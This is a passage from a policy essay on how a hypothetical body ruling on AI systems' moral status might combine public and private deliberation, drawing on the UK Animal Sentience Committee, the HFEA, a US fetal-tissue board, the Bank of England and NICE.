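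PETA is an advocacy group and its complaint is not proof by itself, but PETA could hardly have made it knowing only the members' initials. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had predicted this benefit in a brief supporting PETA. In its summary of *Sullivan v. The University of Washington* (2022), the committee argues that public access to members' identities helps guard against capture by industry. An AI body that streamed every meeting but hid its members' names would also be vulnerable to capture, because viewers could not check who paid the members.

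### How experts react to abuse

Members of a moral-status body could reasonably expect abuse, given how strongly some users feel about their chatbots. Scientists have faced abuse in other public disputes. In October 2021 *Nature* published a survey of 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19. Fifteen percent had received death threats, and 22 percent threats of physical or sexual violence. Those attacked most often were also the most likely to say that the attacks had greatly affected their willingness to speak to the media again.

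*Science* followed in 2022 with a survey of researchers who had published on COVID-19. It contacted 9,585 people, and 510 responded, about 5 percent. Of those, 38 percent reported at least one kind of attack, from insults to death threats. Researchers who had suffered abuse may have been more likely to respond. If none of the others had been attacked, the share among everyone contacted would be 2 percent. The true share is probably well above that, but by how much is unknown. *Nature*'s respondents had also chosen to take part, and all of them had already put themselves in the public eye.

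An older dispute provides better evidence on withdrawal. In 2003 a conservative group circulated a list of researchers with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, many of whom studied sexual behavior or HIV, and members of Congress questioned some of the grants. The sociologist Joanna Kempner later surveyed 82 of the researchers for *The Chilling Effect* (2008). About half had since removed potentially controversial words from grant applications, and a quarter had dropped entire topics from their research. Four had moved to more secure jobs. About a tenth said the controversy had made them more committed to their work.

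Kempner's respondents also volunteered, and they feared for their funding more than for their safety. None of the three surveys measured how many people left an advisory committee or spoke less in its meetings. The surveys support the view that pressure on named experts can change what they are willing to say, but can't show how many members a moral-status body would lose.

Threats could also skew the body's membership. If most came from users who believed their chatbots were conscious, skeptics would have more reason to decline a seat, and the remaining candidates would lean towards granting moral status. The body could reduce this risk without closing its meetings by screening members' mail, keeping home addresses private and paying for security and legal help. Anonymity would reduce the risk further, but it would also prevent the checks that names made possible in Washington.

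### Recipes for conscious machines

Some evidence might be too dangerous to publish, regardless of who was on the panel. Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas's *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) proposes five principles for organizations whose work could create conscious AI, whether or not they intend to. Under one of them, organizations should generally share information with the public, other researchers and the authorities, but withhold it when it could help irresponsible actors build conscious systems that might suffer mistreatment or cause harm. The rules for deciding what to share should also be public.

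Suppose a developer's file shows that adding a certain kind of memory to a chatbot makes it behave as if it is in distress. Other researchers could use this finding to avoid causing distress by accident, but someone careless or cruel could use it to cause distress in thousands of copies. The body could publish the test results and its conclusion but black out the instructions for building the memory.

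Keeping a system's design confidential would be harder if the design was the main evidence. Someone who thinks the right computations are enough for consciousness needs to know which computations the system performs, and hiding them would hide the reason for the ruling. In that case, the classification body could ask specialists from rival schools of thought to examine the full design, and publish what each concluded.

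The classification body should itself decide what counts as hazardous, as EFSA does with confidentiality claims. Butlin and Lappas address their principle to the organizations doing the research, which include developers. But in a case about its own product, a developer could call a design dangerous mainly to keep it from competitors.

Biosecurity provides a precedent. In December 2011 a US government advisory board recommended that *Nature* and *Science* publish two studies of a more transmissible bird flu virus without the details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012, after a closed meeting to review revised versions, the board backed full publication, by 12 votes to 6 for the more disputed paper. Michael Osterholm, a board member, then complained in a letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce that result. Outsiders would have had little chance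 to consider his complaint if the letter had not leaked. The danger of the virus may have justified discussing the research in private, but it was a poor reason to hide how officials had organized the meeting.

### An AI rulebook that the companies have read

The same distinction is at issue in a current dispute over the US government's review of the most capable, or "frontier", AI models. An executive order of June 2, 2026 told officials to create a classified process for deciding which models the review covers, and a voluntary framework for working with developers. Under the framework, developers could give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a covered model before releasing it. "Trusted partners" could also get early access.

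The White House announced in early August that its AI framework was complete but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies involved in the process would receive details of the final version.

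Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes authoritarian government, requested the text under FOIA on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that this secrecy widens the gap between a few industry insiders and everyone else. It says the group wants only the framework, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the way officials choose participants, not the classified thresholds.

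On October 30 the government refused to release any of its 30 records, totaling 60 pages, on its framework for reviewing AI before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of these records, which include the seven-page framework, a draft executive order, and 28 messages that identify trusted partners. The government cited national security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information, and Exemption 5, and said it could not separate out any part of a record for release. The court does not appear to have ruled on these claims.

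Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there may be good reasons to classify the test used on the models, but none to hide how the program works. Publishing the test could help a developer or a foreign government get around it, while disclosing who applies, who decides and who gets access would help them much less.

The claims for the framework itself look weaker. FOIA's national-security exemption covers only properly classified information, and according to the complaint, officials acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified. The deliberative-process privilege also seems poorly suited to a finished document that officials had already shared with the companies it governs. The government may have stronger arguments that don't appear in the index, and Exemption 5 also covers other privileges.

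The framework is for reviewing what models can do, and nothing in the public record suggests that it covers their moral status. But a classification body could end up in a similar position if it shared its draft criteria only with developers, to get their technical advice. Developers would then be the only outsiders who could see the criteria and help to write them.

### Closed to the public, open to insiders

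The most serious objection to closed deliberation as protection from pressure is that the developer can often still find out what a member said, even though the public can't. The people in the meeting may include agency staff, a developer's representative, and academics who will soon see the developer's scientists at a conference. The FCC's closed meetings on pay television, for example, leaked to lobbyists.

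Keeping a secret from a determined company is difficult even if everyone is fairly trustworthy. Suppose 20 people attend a closed session and each has a 3 percent chance of telling someone at the developer what a particular member said. If they act independently, the chance that the developer finds out is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46 percent.

The 3 percent figure is invented, but the chance of a leak rises with every person present. A developer that learns of a member's doubts can send that member a reassuring study or mention a future job. Other outsiders can't reply to the study because they don't know about the doubts or the developer's response.

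Closed meetings would still give members some protection. A developer that had only a secondhand report, which is less reliable than a transcript, could not be sure that a member had kept a promise. Secrecy would best protect members from pressure by angry users and small campaign groups, which would seldom have a source in the room but also have the least power to reward members.

Holding the official meeting in public doesn't solve the problem if members can talk elsewhere. In PETA's *The Culture of Secrecy Ends at the University of Washington* (2025), Lisa Jones-Engel, a former member of the university's animal-research committee who now works for PETA, says two senior colleagues told her early on that some conversations about experiments should not take place in the public meetings. This is one critic's recollection, but it fits what happened at some agencies after the Sunshine Act.

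If a moral-status body deliberated in private, it would need to keep out everyone with a stake in the case, including panel members who represented developers. It would also need a plan for leaks. If a developer learned part of a closed discussion, the body could publish that part at once so that everyone else could respond too.

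## How existing bodies deliberate about embryos and animals

A classification body would have more in common with public bodies that deal with animals, embryos or fetal tissue than with food regulators or drug panels. Members of those public bodies may disagree about what humans owe to the subject of the decision, whereas food and drug panels debate risks to people, and none of their members doubts that people count morally. The University of Washington's animal-research committee is one example of a body that deals with animals. Three other bodies have combined openness and privacy in quite different ways: a UK committee on animal sentience, the UK regulator of fertility treatment and embryo research, and a US board that met for one day in 2020 to judge research on fetal tissue.

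### A sentience committee that doesn't decide who is sentient

The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognizes all vertebrates other than humans as sentient, along with cephalopods such as octopuses and decapods such as crabs. It also created the Animal Sentience Committee, which reports on whether ministers have given "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm those animals. On its website, the committee says it deals with animals' welfare, not with the definition or philosophical meaning of sentience. Ministers can add other invertebrates to the Act's list, but covering AI systems would take new legislation.

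Rost (2026), in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, calls the Act the most concrete legislative precedent for sentience-based governance. The index rates 31 jurisdictions' preparedness for the possibility of sentient AI, and the UK ranks first, with 49 out of 100, partly because of the Act. But the committee is a less useful model for classifying AI systems than that ranking suggests, because Parliament did the classifying rather than the committee.

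Defra, the UK's environment and farming ministry, sets out the committee's rules in its *Animal Sentience Committee Terms of Reference* (2023). The committee publishes its reports in its own name, without needing another body's approval. Its members' names, expertise and interests are public. If a government department refuses a reasonable request for information, the committee can record the refusal in its report, which gives officials some reason to cooperate.

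But Defra's secretary of state appoints the committee's members and can dismiss them, and Defra provides the staff, even though many of the policies that affect animals are Defra's own. The public register of interests can also be incomplete, because a member whose contract with a company is confidential can disclose it privately to the staff instead. If a moral-status body copied this rule, a member could have a consulting contract with an AI developer without the public knowing.

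The public sees little of the committee's discussions. The rules require minutes that accurately record its decisions, but in April 2026 its website listed reports, government responses and letters but no minutes. Another UK body, the Animals in Science Committee, publishes its minutes. They describe the questions members asked about a plan to replace animal tests, without naming who asked them (Animals in Science Committee, 2026).

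The Animal Sentience Committee tries to reach consensus. If members can't agree, they look for a position they can all accept, and the report should note any differences of view. The chair decides the final text. The rules don't provide for votes or signed minority opinions, so readers depend on the chair to describe a disagreement fairly.

### Ministers must reply, but they don't have to agree

In the 2022 debate on the bill, the minister Jo Churchill told MPs that ministers would not have to accept the committee's findings but would have to respond "promptly and openly" (Parallel Parliament, 2022). The Act gives them three months to respond, not counting long breaks when Parliament isn't sitting. In April 2026 the committee's website listed ten reports and six responses, and the government published two more responses that summer.

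The responses show what this duty can achieve. The Animal Sentience Committee's *XL Bullies and the Dangerous Dogs Act* (2025), one of its more critical reports, examined the ban on a type of large dog. According to Vet Times, the report concluded that the government had lacked the data to understand the ban's effects when it introduced it. The committee also complained that a taskforce on responsible dog ownership had been allowed to stagnate. In its *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report on XL Bullies* (2026), the UK government promised to consider the taskforce's recommendations.

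Two reports from March 2026 had little more visible effect. The committee welcomed new limits on lead ammunition but worried that hunters might wound more animals if they switched ammunition without changing how they hunt. The UK government's *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report* (2026) mostly noted these views. The government had announced the restriction nine months before the committee reported. The safety regulator did change the policy after its own earlier consultation, extending the transition period for bullets from 18 months to three years.

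The committee also wanted a UK-wide ban on selling glue traps for rodents. *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee* (2026) recognizes the merit of the idea and describes it as "being considered," but the UK government first wants to see how a new ban in Scotland works.

According to Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from the Animal Sentience Committee regarding their two new reports* (2026), the government's responses to the two reports were due on July 8 and 9. The government published them on July 31 and September 7. Ministers may still have met the deadline, because parliamentary breaks don't count toward it and the original due dates may not have accounted for all of them.

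The Animal Sentience Committee's work comes closest to moral-status classification in its 2026 opinion, *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’*, signed by two members, Anna Meredith and Penny Hawkins. They compared ten UK laws and found that the definition of "animal" varied widely. For example, the 2022 Act recognizes crabs and lobsters as sentient, but the law on animal experiments doesn't cover them, so researchers don't need a license to perform painful procedures on them. Meredith and Hawkins asked for a clear process for reviewing new evidence of sentience, including in insects and spiders.

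Ministers don't have to answer that request because the opinion was not a formal report, as the Animal Sentience Committee (2026) explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee. So ministers' duty to reply covers the Animal Sentience Committee's views on dog laws and glue traps, but not its most direct advice on how the state should decide which animals are sentient.

Criticism of the committee's independence began before it was set up, when the Countryside Alliance (2022), which campaigns for rural interests including hunting, objected that the bill left the committee's membership, structure and resources too open and that a minister could easily change the terms of reference. Little criticism of its independence seems to have been published since then. The government has offered little evidence of the committee's effect. Asked in Parliament in early 2026 how effectively Defra engaged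 with the committee's reports, minister Angela Eagle replied that the ministry greatly valued the committee's work and responded as the law required. Her answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Animal Sentience Committee* (2026), contains no assessment of whether any policy had changed.

The committee may have had more influence in private. It can advise departments informally while they are still drafting a policy, when ministers can change it without embarrassment. Outsiders don't see this advice, so they can't measure its effect.

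### Public policy and private licensing

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) makes binding decisions on licences for fertility clinics and embryo research in the UK. In 1984 a government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended allowing research on human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilization. Three members published a dissent opposing all such research. After years of argument over whether to allow embryo research at all, Parliament adopted the 14-day limit in the 1990 law that governs HFEA licensing.

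The HFEA therefore starts from a moral compromise that it can't change. It can license a research project only if it is satisfied that the project needs to use embryos. It can't use its members' views on the moral status of embryos as grounds to refuse every project or to drop the limit. The law also requires at least half of the HFEA's members to be neither doctors nor scientists involved in embryo research or fertility treatment.

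The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) makes policy in public board meetings. Anyone can attend, read the papers or listen to a recording. In January 2026, for example, the board heard of plans to review how the HFEA licenses testing for chromosomal disorders. The HFEA currently treats these disorders as effectively one group, and testing technology has advanced. A classification body would face similar questions whenever better tests showed that a single category covered very different AI systems.

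Smaller committees decide individual cases in private. One handles licenses, and another rules on matters such as which inherited conditions clinics can test embryos for. The public learns of their decisions later, from published minutes and summaries that the chairs give at board meetings. HFEA (2019) describes one such update, on a licensing meeting whose minutes had not been published when the board last met.

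The summaries can give very little detail. In HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 25 September 2024* (2024), the chair of the licensing committee mentions a decision to lift a clinic's suspension and a "stimulating discussion" about a research center's license. Readers would need the committee's own minutes to learn what was discussed. Nobody can appeal a decision on behalf of the embryos, though a clinic that disagrees with it can appeal.

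Three people, all new staff, observed the licensing committee's January 2026 meeting (HFEA, 2026). Observers give written feedback, which goes into a review of the committee's effectiveness. This lets someone outside the committee criticize how members argue without exposing members to public pressure, although new employees may hesitate to criticize the people they work for.

The HFEA has also become more open. Until 2009 it withheld inspection reports on serious incidents at clinics, along with the licensing minutes about them. Its then chair, Lisa Jardine, explained that the HFEA had wanted clinics to trust that it aimed to learn from mistakes, not punish people for them, and that it now had a solid enough foundation to publish. AI developers might similarly argue that they would report signs of distress in their models more readily if the reports stayed private. It is unclear whether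 clinics reported fewer incidents once publication began.

### Fourteen proposals in one day

In the United States, the health department created the Human Fetal Tissue Research Ethics Advisory Board in February 2020. Scientists had applied to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for money to do research with tissue from elective abortions, and peer reviewers had recommended the projects for funding. The board had to advise the health secretary, Alex Azar, on whether the government should withhold the money for ethical reasons.

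According to NIH's *Report of the Human Fetal Tissue Research Ethics Advisory Board* (2020), Azar, as secretary, could normally withhold money from a project on ethical grounds only if a majority of the board recommended doing so. The exception was if the board supported a project and he found that recommendation arbitrary and capricious.

The board had 15 members and met once, on July 31. The public could hear the introductions, the explanation of the rules and the public comments. The rest of the meeting was closed, on the grounds that the proposals and discussion could reveal trade secrets and personal information. The government announced the meeting about two weeks ahead but, according to AAMC, the association of US medical colleges, named the members only on the morning of the meeting. People who had prepared comments could not have known whom they would be addressing.

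The published report briefly describes the discussion of each proposal and gives a tally of votes without names. The board recommended withholding money from 13 of the 14 projects.

| Votes to withhold funds | Votes not to withhold | Number of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 2 |
| 14 | 1 | 3 |
| 13 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 |
| 11 | 3, with one member recused | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 9 | 1 |

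Many of the objections in the report are specific. Some members thought a literature search was too short, a consent form left out required assurances, or researchers hadn't explained how much tissue they needed. Other objections would have applied to almost any proposal. In the discussion of the project that lost 8–7, one member asked whether a woman's consent to donate fetal tissue could ever be valid, given how vulnerable she was. Another member found a different study "too interwoven with the practice of abortion."

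Outsiders can't check most of the specific objections, because the report leaves out identifying details of the proposals. It does not reproduce the search that members found too short or the form they found inadequate. A similar report on an AI system might state that "some members" distrusted a developer's tests, but readers could not judge whether the distrust was reasonable unless the tests were in a public docket.

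Members also had to recommend either withholding the money or not withholding it. Several liked particular projects apart from their use of fetal tissue, but could not vote for a revised version. Some researchers had included the tissue because NIH had asked them to compare new methods with existing ones that used it.

### The dispute over who sat on the board

The report ends with a dissent by two unnamed members. They wrote that "a large majority" of the board was publicly opposed to any research with fetal tissue, and that the board's purpose was to block as many projects as possible. They added that this would be self-defeating, because scientists could not develop substitutes for fetal tissue without comparing them with fetal tissue itself.

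Scientific organizations agreed with the dissenters. The stem-cell research society ISSCR said that opponents of the research had dominated the board. AAMC joined nearly 70 institutions and health groups in urging Azar to reject recommendations they thought reflected a predetermined objective. The House Science Committee warned Azar in a letter that following the advice might violate NIH's scientific integrity policy.

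The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Biased Science Board Threatens Future Fetal Tissue Research* also objected that a board with scientists on it was judging ethics instead of scientific merit. This objection is weaker, since peer reviewers had already judged the science. National Catholic Register's *Pro-Lifers Hail HHS Ethics Board’s Findings Against Fetal Tissue Research* reported that pro-life advocates thought an ethical review was long overdue. The government had not convened such a board since 1993.

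The law had tried to produce a mixed membership. It required at least one lawyer, one ethicist, one practicing physician and one theologian, and between a third and half of the members had to be accomplished scientists. But a quota for professions doesn't guarantee a range of moral views, because people in any of these professions can support or oppose fetal-tissue research.

The tallies can be used to partly check the claim that the result was predetermined. Nine members voted in favor of one project, so at most six could have voted to withhold the money every time, but a bloc of six would have needed only two more votes for a majority. The two unanimous votes show that even the dissenters, who generally supported the research, found two of the proposals ethically inadequate.

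If supporters of the research had replaced three members who voted to withhold the money, and everyone else had voted the same way, at most four of the 13 recommendations would have changed (the 8–7 vote and the three 10–5 votes). Membership could therefore have decided several cases, but the tallies don't show that it decided all of them. The calculation can't account for how different colleagues might have changed the discussion.

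BioCentury's *Recommendations to block fetal tissue funding break precedent* (2020) noted that the final decision was Azar's. The board's report therefore can't show how many of the projects lost their funding. In April 2021 the next administration stopped sending such proposals to an ethics board.

### What openness changed

The three bodies had different powers as well as different rules on openness.

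| | Animal Sentience Committee | HFEA | Fetal-tissue board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main moral question | Parliament listed the sentient animals | Parliament set a 14-day limit | Members judged the ethics of each project |
| Open | Reports, members' interests, government responses | Policy meetings; licensing minutes afterwards | Introductions and public comments; report with tallies |
| Closed | Meetings | Licensing discussions | Proposals, discussion and voting |
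| Effect | Ministers must reply to formal reports | Binding, with a right of appeal for clinics | Allowed the secretary to withhold funds |

Openness did most to expose possible bias on the fetal-tissue board, mainly because the members' names and the dissent were public. Critics could look up each member's past statements about fetal tissue, much as PETA used names to examine the animal-research committee in Washington. Opening the whole meeting would have shown who objected to abortion in general and who objected specifically to the consent forms. It might not have changed many votes, because members who already publicly opposed the research had little reason to hide their views.

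None of these records shows that a body reversed a decision because the public could watch it. The Animal Sentience Committee has made ministers explain themselves in public, which is useful even when they don't change their minds, but its influence on policy is hard to find. The fetal-tissue board published more about its disagreements than the sentience committee does, and the board's critics still rejected the result.

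The HFEA has regulated embryo research for more than 30 years while discussing individual licenses in private. This suggests a public body can keep working on a morally divisive subject without opening every discussion. But Parliament's compromise or the public's growing familiarity with fertility treatment may have done more than the HFEA's mix of public and private meetings to make people accept its decisions.

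The bodies' mandates seem to explain more of the contrast than their openness does, although three bodies in two countries are too few to be sure. Both UK bodies can leave the hardest moral question to Parliament. The US board's members could reopen it with every proposal, and they did so in a country bitterly divided over abortion. An AI classification body would probably be in a similar or harder position than the US board, because it would have to decide moral status itself. If a legislature first settled what counted, for example by making sentience the test, the body's task would be closer to the HFEA's. But deciding whether a particular system was sentient would still be harder than checking whether an embryo had passed the 14-day limit.

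### A subject that can talk

The three bodies have not needed a rule for handling statements from the subject of a proceeding, because embryos and lobsters take no part in the proceedings about them. An AI system, however, could answer a panel's questions, object to a draft ruling or ask the panel to protect it. Members would have to decide whether to treat its statements as testimony, as one side's argument or as more data about a machine that produces text.

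An AI system's ability to use language also makes publication riskier. If a classification body published which of a chatbot's statements had persuaded its members, later models could learn to repeat those statements from their training data, just as they could learn published test questions. Publishing the evidence that crabs feel pain did not carry this risk, because crabs cannot learn from it. Rost notes that one major assessment of AI consciousness examined systems' architecture because a system could mimic behavioral signs without being conscious.

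A developer can also quickly train an AI system to behave and testify in ways that suit the developer. A farmer might breed hens that show less distress, but that takes generations, and the hens still couldn't tell an inspector how they felt.

A made-up example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a panel starts with a 20 percent probability that a chatbot is sentient. Without special training, 60 percent of sentient chatbots and 20 percent of non-sentient ones would claim to have feelings. If this chatbot makes that claim, the probability of sentience becomes

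(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43 percent.

If there is an even chance that the developer trained the chatbot to make the claim whether or not it is sentient, a sentient chatbot would make it 80 percent of the time and a non-sentient one 60 percent of the time. The claim would then raise the probability of sentience from 20 percent to only 25 percent. If the panel knows that the developer trained the chatbot this way, it learns nothing from the claim, and the probability stays at 20 percent. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that denies having feelings. A panel on animals or embryos also has to worry about slanted studies, but nobody can, in a few days, change what the animal or embryo itself does.

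The developer can also alter the system while the case is open. Embryos change too, but on a timetable that biologists know, so Parliament could set a legal limit in days. The Animal Sentience Committee first wrote to Defra about XL Bully dogs in February 2024, reported in November 2025 and received a formal response in March 2026. The dogs changed little in those 25 months, but a developer would probably have replaced its chatbot several times.

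Suppose the case began because a chatbot gave up rewards to avoid a certain task, and the developer retrained it before the vote so that it no longer gave them up. The retraining might have removed a source of distress, or only the chatbot's way of showing distress. The members would need new evidence to tell which, and the developer might change the system again before they had it.

A developer can save an exact copy of a model, so different laboratories can run the same test on it years later, which they can't do with an individual lobster. A saved copy would let the panel finish its case, but members would still have to decide whether their findings applied to the version in use by then.

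## Opening some stages and closing others

A classification body can open some stages of a case to the public and close others. It could hear the evidence in public and deliberate in private, so that outsiders see the developer answer questions but not the members' debate about the answers. It could publish members' reasons but not their remarks, so that readers learn why a member voted for moral status but not that the same member leaned the other way a week earlier. It could also keep a transcript and release it years later, when fewer people have a reason to punish or reward members for what they said.

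Two British institutions have combined these methods for years. The Bank of England publishes reasons at once and transcripts after eight years. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on which treatments to pay for, hears evidence in public and agrees its recommendations in private.

### The Bank of England's unrecorded meeting

In March 2014 the Bank of England told Parliament that it taped the meetings of its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates, and deleted the tapes once it published the minutes. Its governor, Mark Carney, then asked Kevin Warsh, a former governor of the US Federal Reserve, whether the Bank should publish transcripts.

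For *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee* (2014), Warsh interviewed the committee's members and listened to recordings of some meetings. He reported that the nine members behaved quite differently on the two days of each meeting. On the first afternoon they tried out explanations for puzzles in the economic data and dropped the ones that failed. The next morning each member spoke for five to ten minutes, usually from a prepared statement, and voted. Warsh called the first day inquiry and the second advocacy, terms borrowed from research on how companies make decisions.

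Warsh thought publication would do much more damage to inquiry, because people testing an idea need to be free to abandon it. The review therefore advised the Bank to stop recording the first day, and to release transcripts of the second after five to ten years, along with the staff briefings. In return, the minutes would give more detail about the first day's competing explanations and how much weight members gave them. The Bank would also publish each member's vote immediately. Warsh rejected live broadcasts because he expected members to read cautious scripts or play to the cameras.

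The Bank of England (2014) accepted the recommendations and chose an eight-year delay. It also decided to publish the minutes on the same day as the decision, so it had to spread the meetings over a week to give staff time to write the minutes.

| Day | What members do | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday | Discuss the economy freely | A summary in the minutes; no transcript |
| Monday | Discuss what to do about interest rates | A summary in the minutes; a transcript after eight years |
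| Wednesday | Vote | Names and votes the next day; a transcript after eight years |
| Thursday | | The decision and the minutes |

The Bank of England published the first transcripts in January 2024, in *2015 Monetary Policy Committee documentation* (2024). It released the 2017 transcripts in January 2026, and its *Monetary policy* page, updated in August 2026, still describes this arrangement.

The minutes still attribute much of the general discussion to unnamed groups, such as the "other members" in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, February 2026*. But they now also include short statements under members' own names, as Bruce (2026) shows in *QUOTES-Bank of England policymakers set out views on rates outlook in minutes*. In June 2026, for example, Megan Greene explained her vote for a higher rate by saying that a "proactive hike" should help anchor inflation expectations.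 Readers can see her reasons on the day of the decision, but they won't see her remarks at the meeting until the 2030s.

It is hard to say whether the arrangement has worked. LSE's *CSB Bank of England* says that Warsh used research by the LSE professor Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey to resist calls to transcribe everything, but this explains only the origin of the design. VoxEU's *Bank of England fails its transparency test* welcomed the decision to commission a review but objected to the Bank's response. Nobody can repeat the Federal Reserve study at the Bank, because the Bank deleted its old tapes and no longer records the free discussion. The transcripts also leave out the meeting at which members are most likely to change their minds, so historians can read what each member finally argued but can't tell who persuaded them.

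Warsh also advised against publishing transcripts from the Bank's arm that supervises individual banks and insurers. That work depends on confidential data about particular firms, and a transcript could destabilize a firm already in trouble. A moral-status body would face a similar problem when it ruled on one developer's chatbot, though less so when it revised its criteria for all systems. The comparison isn't exact, because a bank can collapse if its customers panic, whereas a developer would mostly risk lost sales. A ruling on moral status would also be meant for everyone, while bank supervisors speak mainly to the firm.

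### NICE's public and private halves

NICE opened its committee meetings to the public after criticism of its decisions on certain drugs. HSJ, a magazine for health managers, reported that NICE's chair, Michael Rawlins, told members of Parliament in 2007 that the public would be able to "hear the reasoning behind the judgements."

*Developing the guidance*, a chapter of NICE's current manual, describes how committee meetings run. In Part 1, which is public, members declare their interests, discuss the evidence, and question clinicians, patients and an outside academic group that has reviewed the company's submission. Company representatives answer questions and can correct factual errors. In Part 2, the public leaves and the committee considers confidential information. The chair can ask company representatives to stay for that discussion, but they must leave before members agree the recommendations.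 Members usually decide by consensus, and the minutes note any vote.

NICE closes Part 2 mainly to protect commercial secrets, since its recommendations often depend on confidential discounts. It protects candor with a separate rule that applies even in the public part. NICE's *Common questions and answers about virtual meetings in public* (2025) says observers may take notes and report which issues came up, but they can't record the meeting, report it live or quote a participant without permission, even anonymously. NICE says it wants people to speak freely without worrying about being misquoted.

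That rule restrains journalists more than companies. At a 2009 meeting on kidney cancer drugs, the other observers came from drug companies and patient groups, according to Cancer Research UK's *NICE meets to decide about kidney cancer drugs* (2009). A company's observer could list the skeptical members without quoting anyone. If a moral-status body copied the rule, the developer under review could also learn which members were skeptical, but newspaper readers would not learn who had said what.

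Two of NICE's other practices would work badly for a moral-status body. NICE gives the owner of confidential data the final say on releasing it, although it forbids companies to black out their study methods. NICE may also tell a company privately that the committee has turned down its medicine, and on what assumptions, so that the company can offer a bigger discount within seven days. This early warning makes sense in a dispute about price, but a developer that received one could retrain its model before the public heard about the ruling.

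An Israeli committee on health funding is more open than NICE in one respect. After years of accusations about vested interests, it began admitting health journalists, and it now publishes transcripts of its discussions. *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* finds that the public still gets only a partial account of the committee's reasons. A moral-status body could likewise publish full transcripts and leave readers unsure why it reached its decision.

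### A frontier model under three regimes

In a hypothetical case, a panel of seven publicly named members must decide whether a new frontier model deserves protection. Under the fully open regime, the panel publishes the file and streams every meeting. Under the fully closed regime, it publishes only the ruling. Under the mixed regime, it has a public docket, public hearings and a contact log. The members then discuss the case in private without a recording, hold a transcribed decision meeting, and publish their votes and reasons with the ruling.

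| Event in 2027 | Fully open | Fully closed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 11: the developer files its studies | Everyone can read them | Only the panel and its staff can | Everyone can, apart from redacted passages |
| March 9: a company scientist admits that the developer trained the model to deny having feelings | Everyone hears it live | Only the people in the room hear it | Everyone hears it live |
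| April 13: Dr. Lee, a member, says the denials are worthless as evidence, then partly retracts this | Everyone hears it live | The panel and staff hear it, and the developer may through a leak | As in the closed regime |
| April 15: the developer calls Dr. Lee | The log shows the call by April 17 | Nobody else learns of it | The log shows the call by April 17 |
| April 20: the panel votes 4–3 for protection, with Dr. Lee in the majority | Everyone sees who voted for what | Only the panel and staff know | Only the panel and staff know |
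| April 22: the panel publishes its ruling | Everyone reads the reasons | Everyone learns the result | Everyone learns the result, the votes and the reasons |
| Years later | Nothing new | Nothing new | The transcript of the decision meeting comes out |

Under the open regime, the developer, campaigners and attached users learn in the week before the vote that Dr. Lee is wavering. All of them can try to influence her, but the campaigners and users can also see what the developer is trying. Under the closed regime, only a well-connected developer is likely to find out, and it can call her without anyone else knowing. The mixed regime has the same risk of a leak, but a call to Dr. Lee should appear in the log before she votes.

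The mixed regime gives Dr. Lee little protection once the ruling is out. Everyone knows that she was in the 4–3 majority and that the result could change if she changed her mind. Private deliberation would have delayed the pressure on her until the developer's next model came up for review.

### Testing the tools against five threats

A register of commissioned studies, like EFSA's, is the tool most likely to catch a developer that withholds a study with unfavorable results. It would work even under the closed regime, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the body's staff had checked the register. NICE requires a company's medical director to sign a statement that the company has disclosed all the relevant trial data, and the company must let drug regulators send NICE their copies of the data. An AI developer's chief scientist could sign a similar statement, although there might be no regulator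 with a second copy of the data.

The contact log is the right tool for dealing with private calls from developers. Streaming the deliberations would show developers which member to call, and named votes would show them whether the call had worked.

Threats to members are a reason to prefer the closed regime. The mixed regime hides a member's doubts but not the vote, so someone who wanted revenge could learn from the ruling how the member voted. A log could record a threat and help the police, but it wouldn't prevent further threats.

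None of the three regimes prevents an official from stacking the panel, because that happens before the first case opens. Named votes and open debate can expose the stacking afterwards. Minority opinions help only if the official has left someone on the panel who disagrees. A contact log that covers only panel members would not record a developer's lobbying of the official who chose them.

Drift is harder to recognize. If members became more willing to protect chatbots as chatbots grew more popular, they might be following opinion polls, or they might have reconsidered a question of values. A body could require members to state in each ruling whether the evidence had changed since the last one, or only the weight they gave it. Readers could then check this against the docket. Warsh worried about the opposite problem, that members would cling to their recent remarks once these became public,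 even when they should change their minds.

The verdicts in the table are inferences from how similar tools have worked elsewhere.

| Tool | Withheld study | Private call | Threatened member | Stacked panel | Drift with opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docket with a study register | Catches | Misses | Misses | Misses | Partly catches |
| Open evidence hearings | Partly catches | Misses | Misses | Partly catches | Misses |
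| Open deliberation | Misses | Makes worse | Makes worse | Partly catches | Makes worse |
| Named votes | Misses | Makes worse | Makes worse | Catches, after the vote | Makes worse |
| Minority opinions | Partly catch | Miss | Make worse, if signed | Partly catch | Partly catch |
| Contact log | Misses | Catches, if someone logs it | Partly catches | Misses | Misses |
| Delayed transcript | Misses | Partly catches, years late | Misses | Partly catches, years late | Partly catches, years late |

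### How long to keep a transcript sealed

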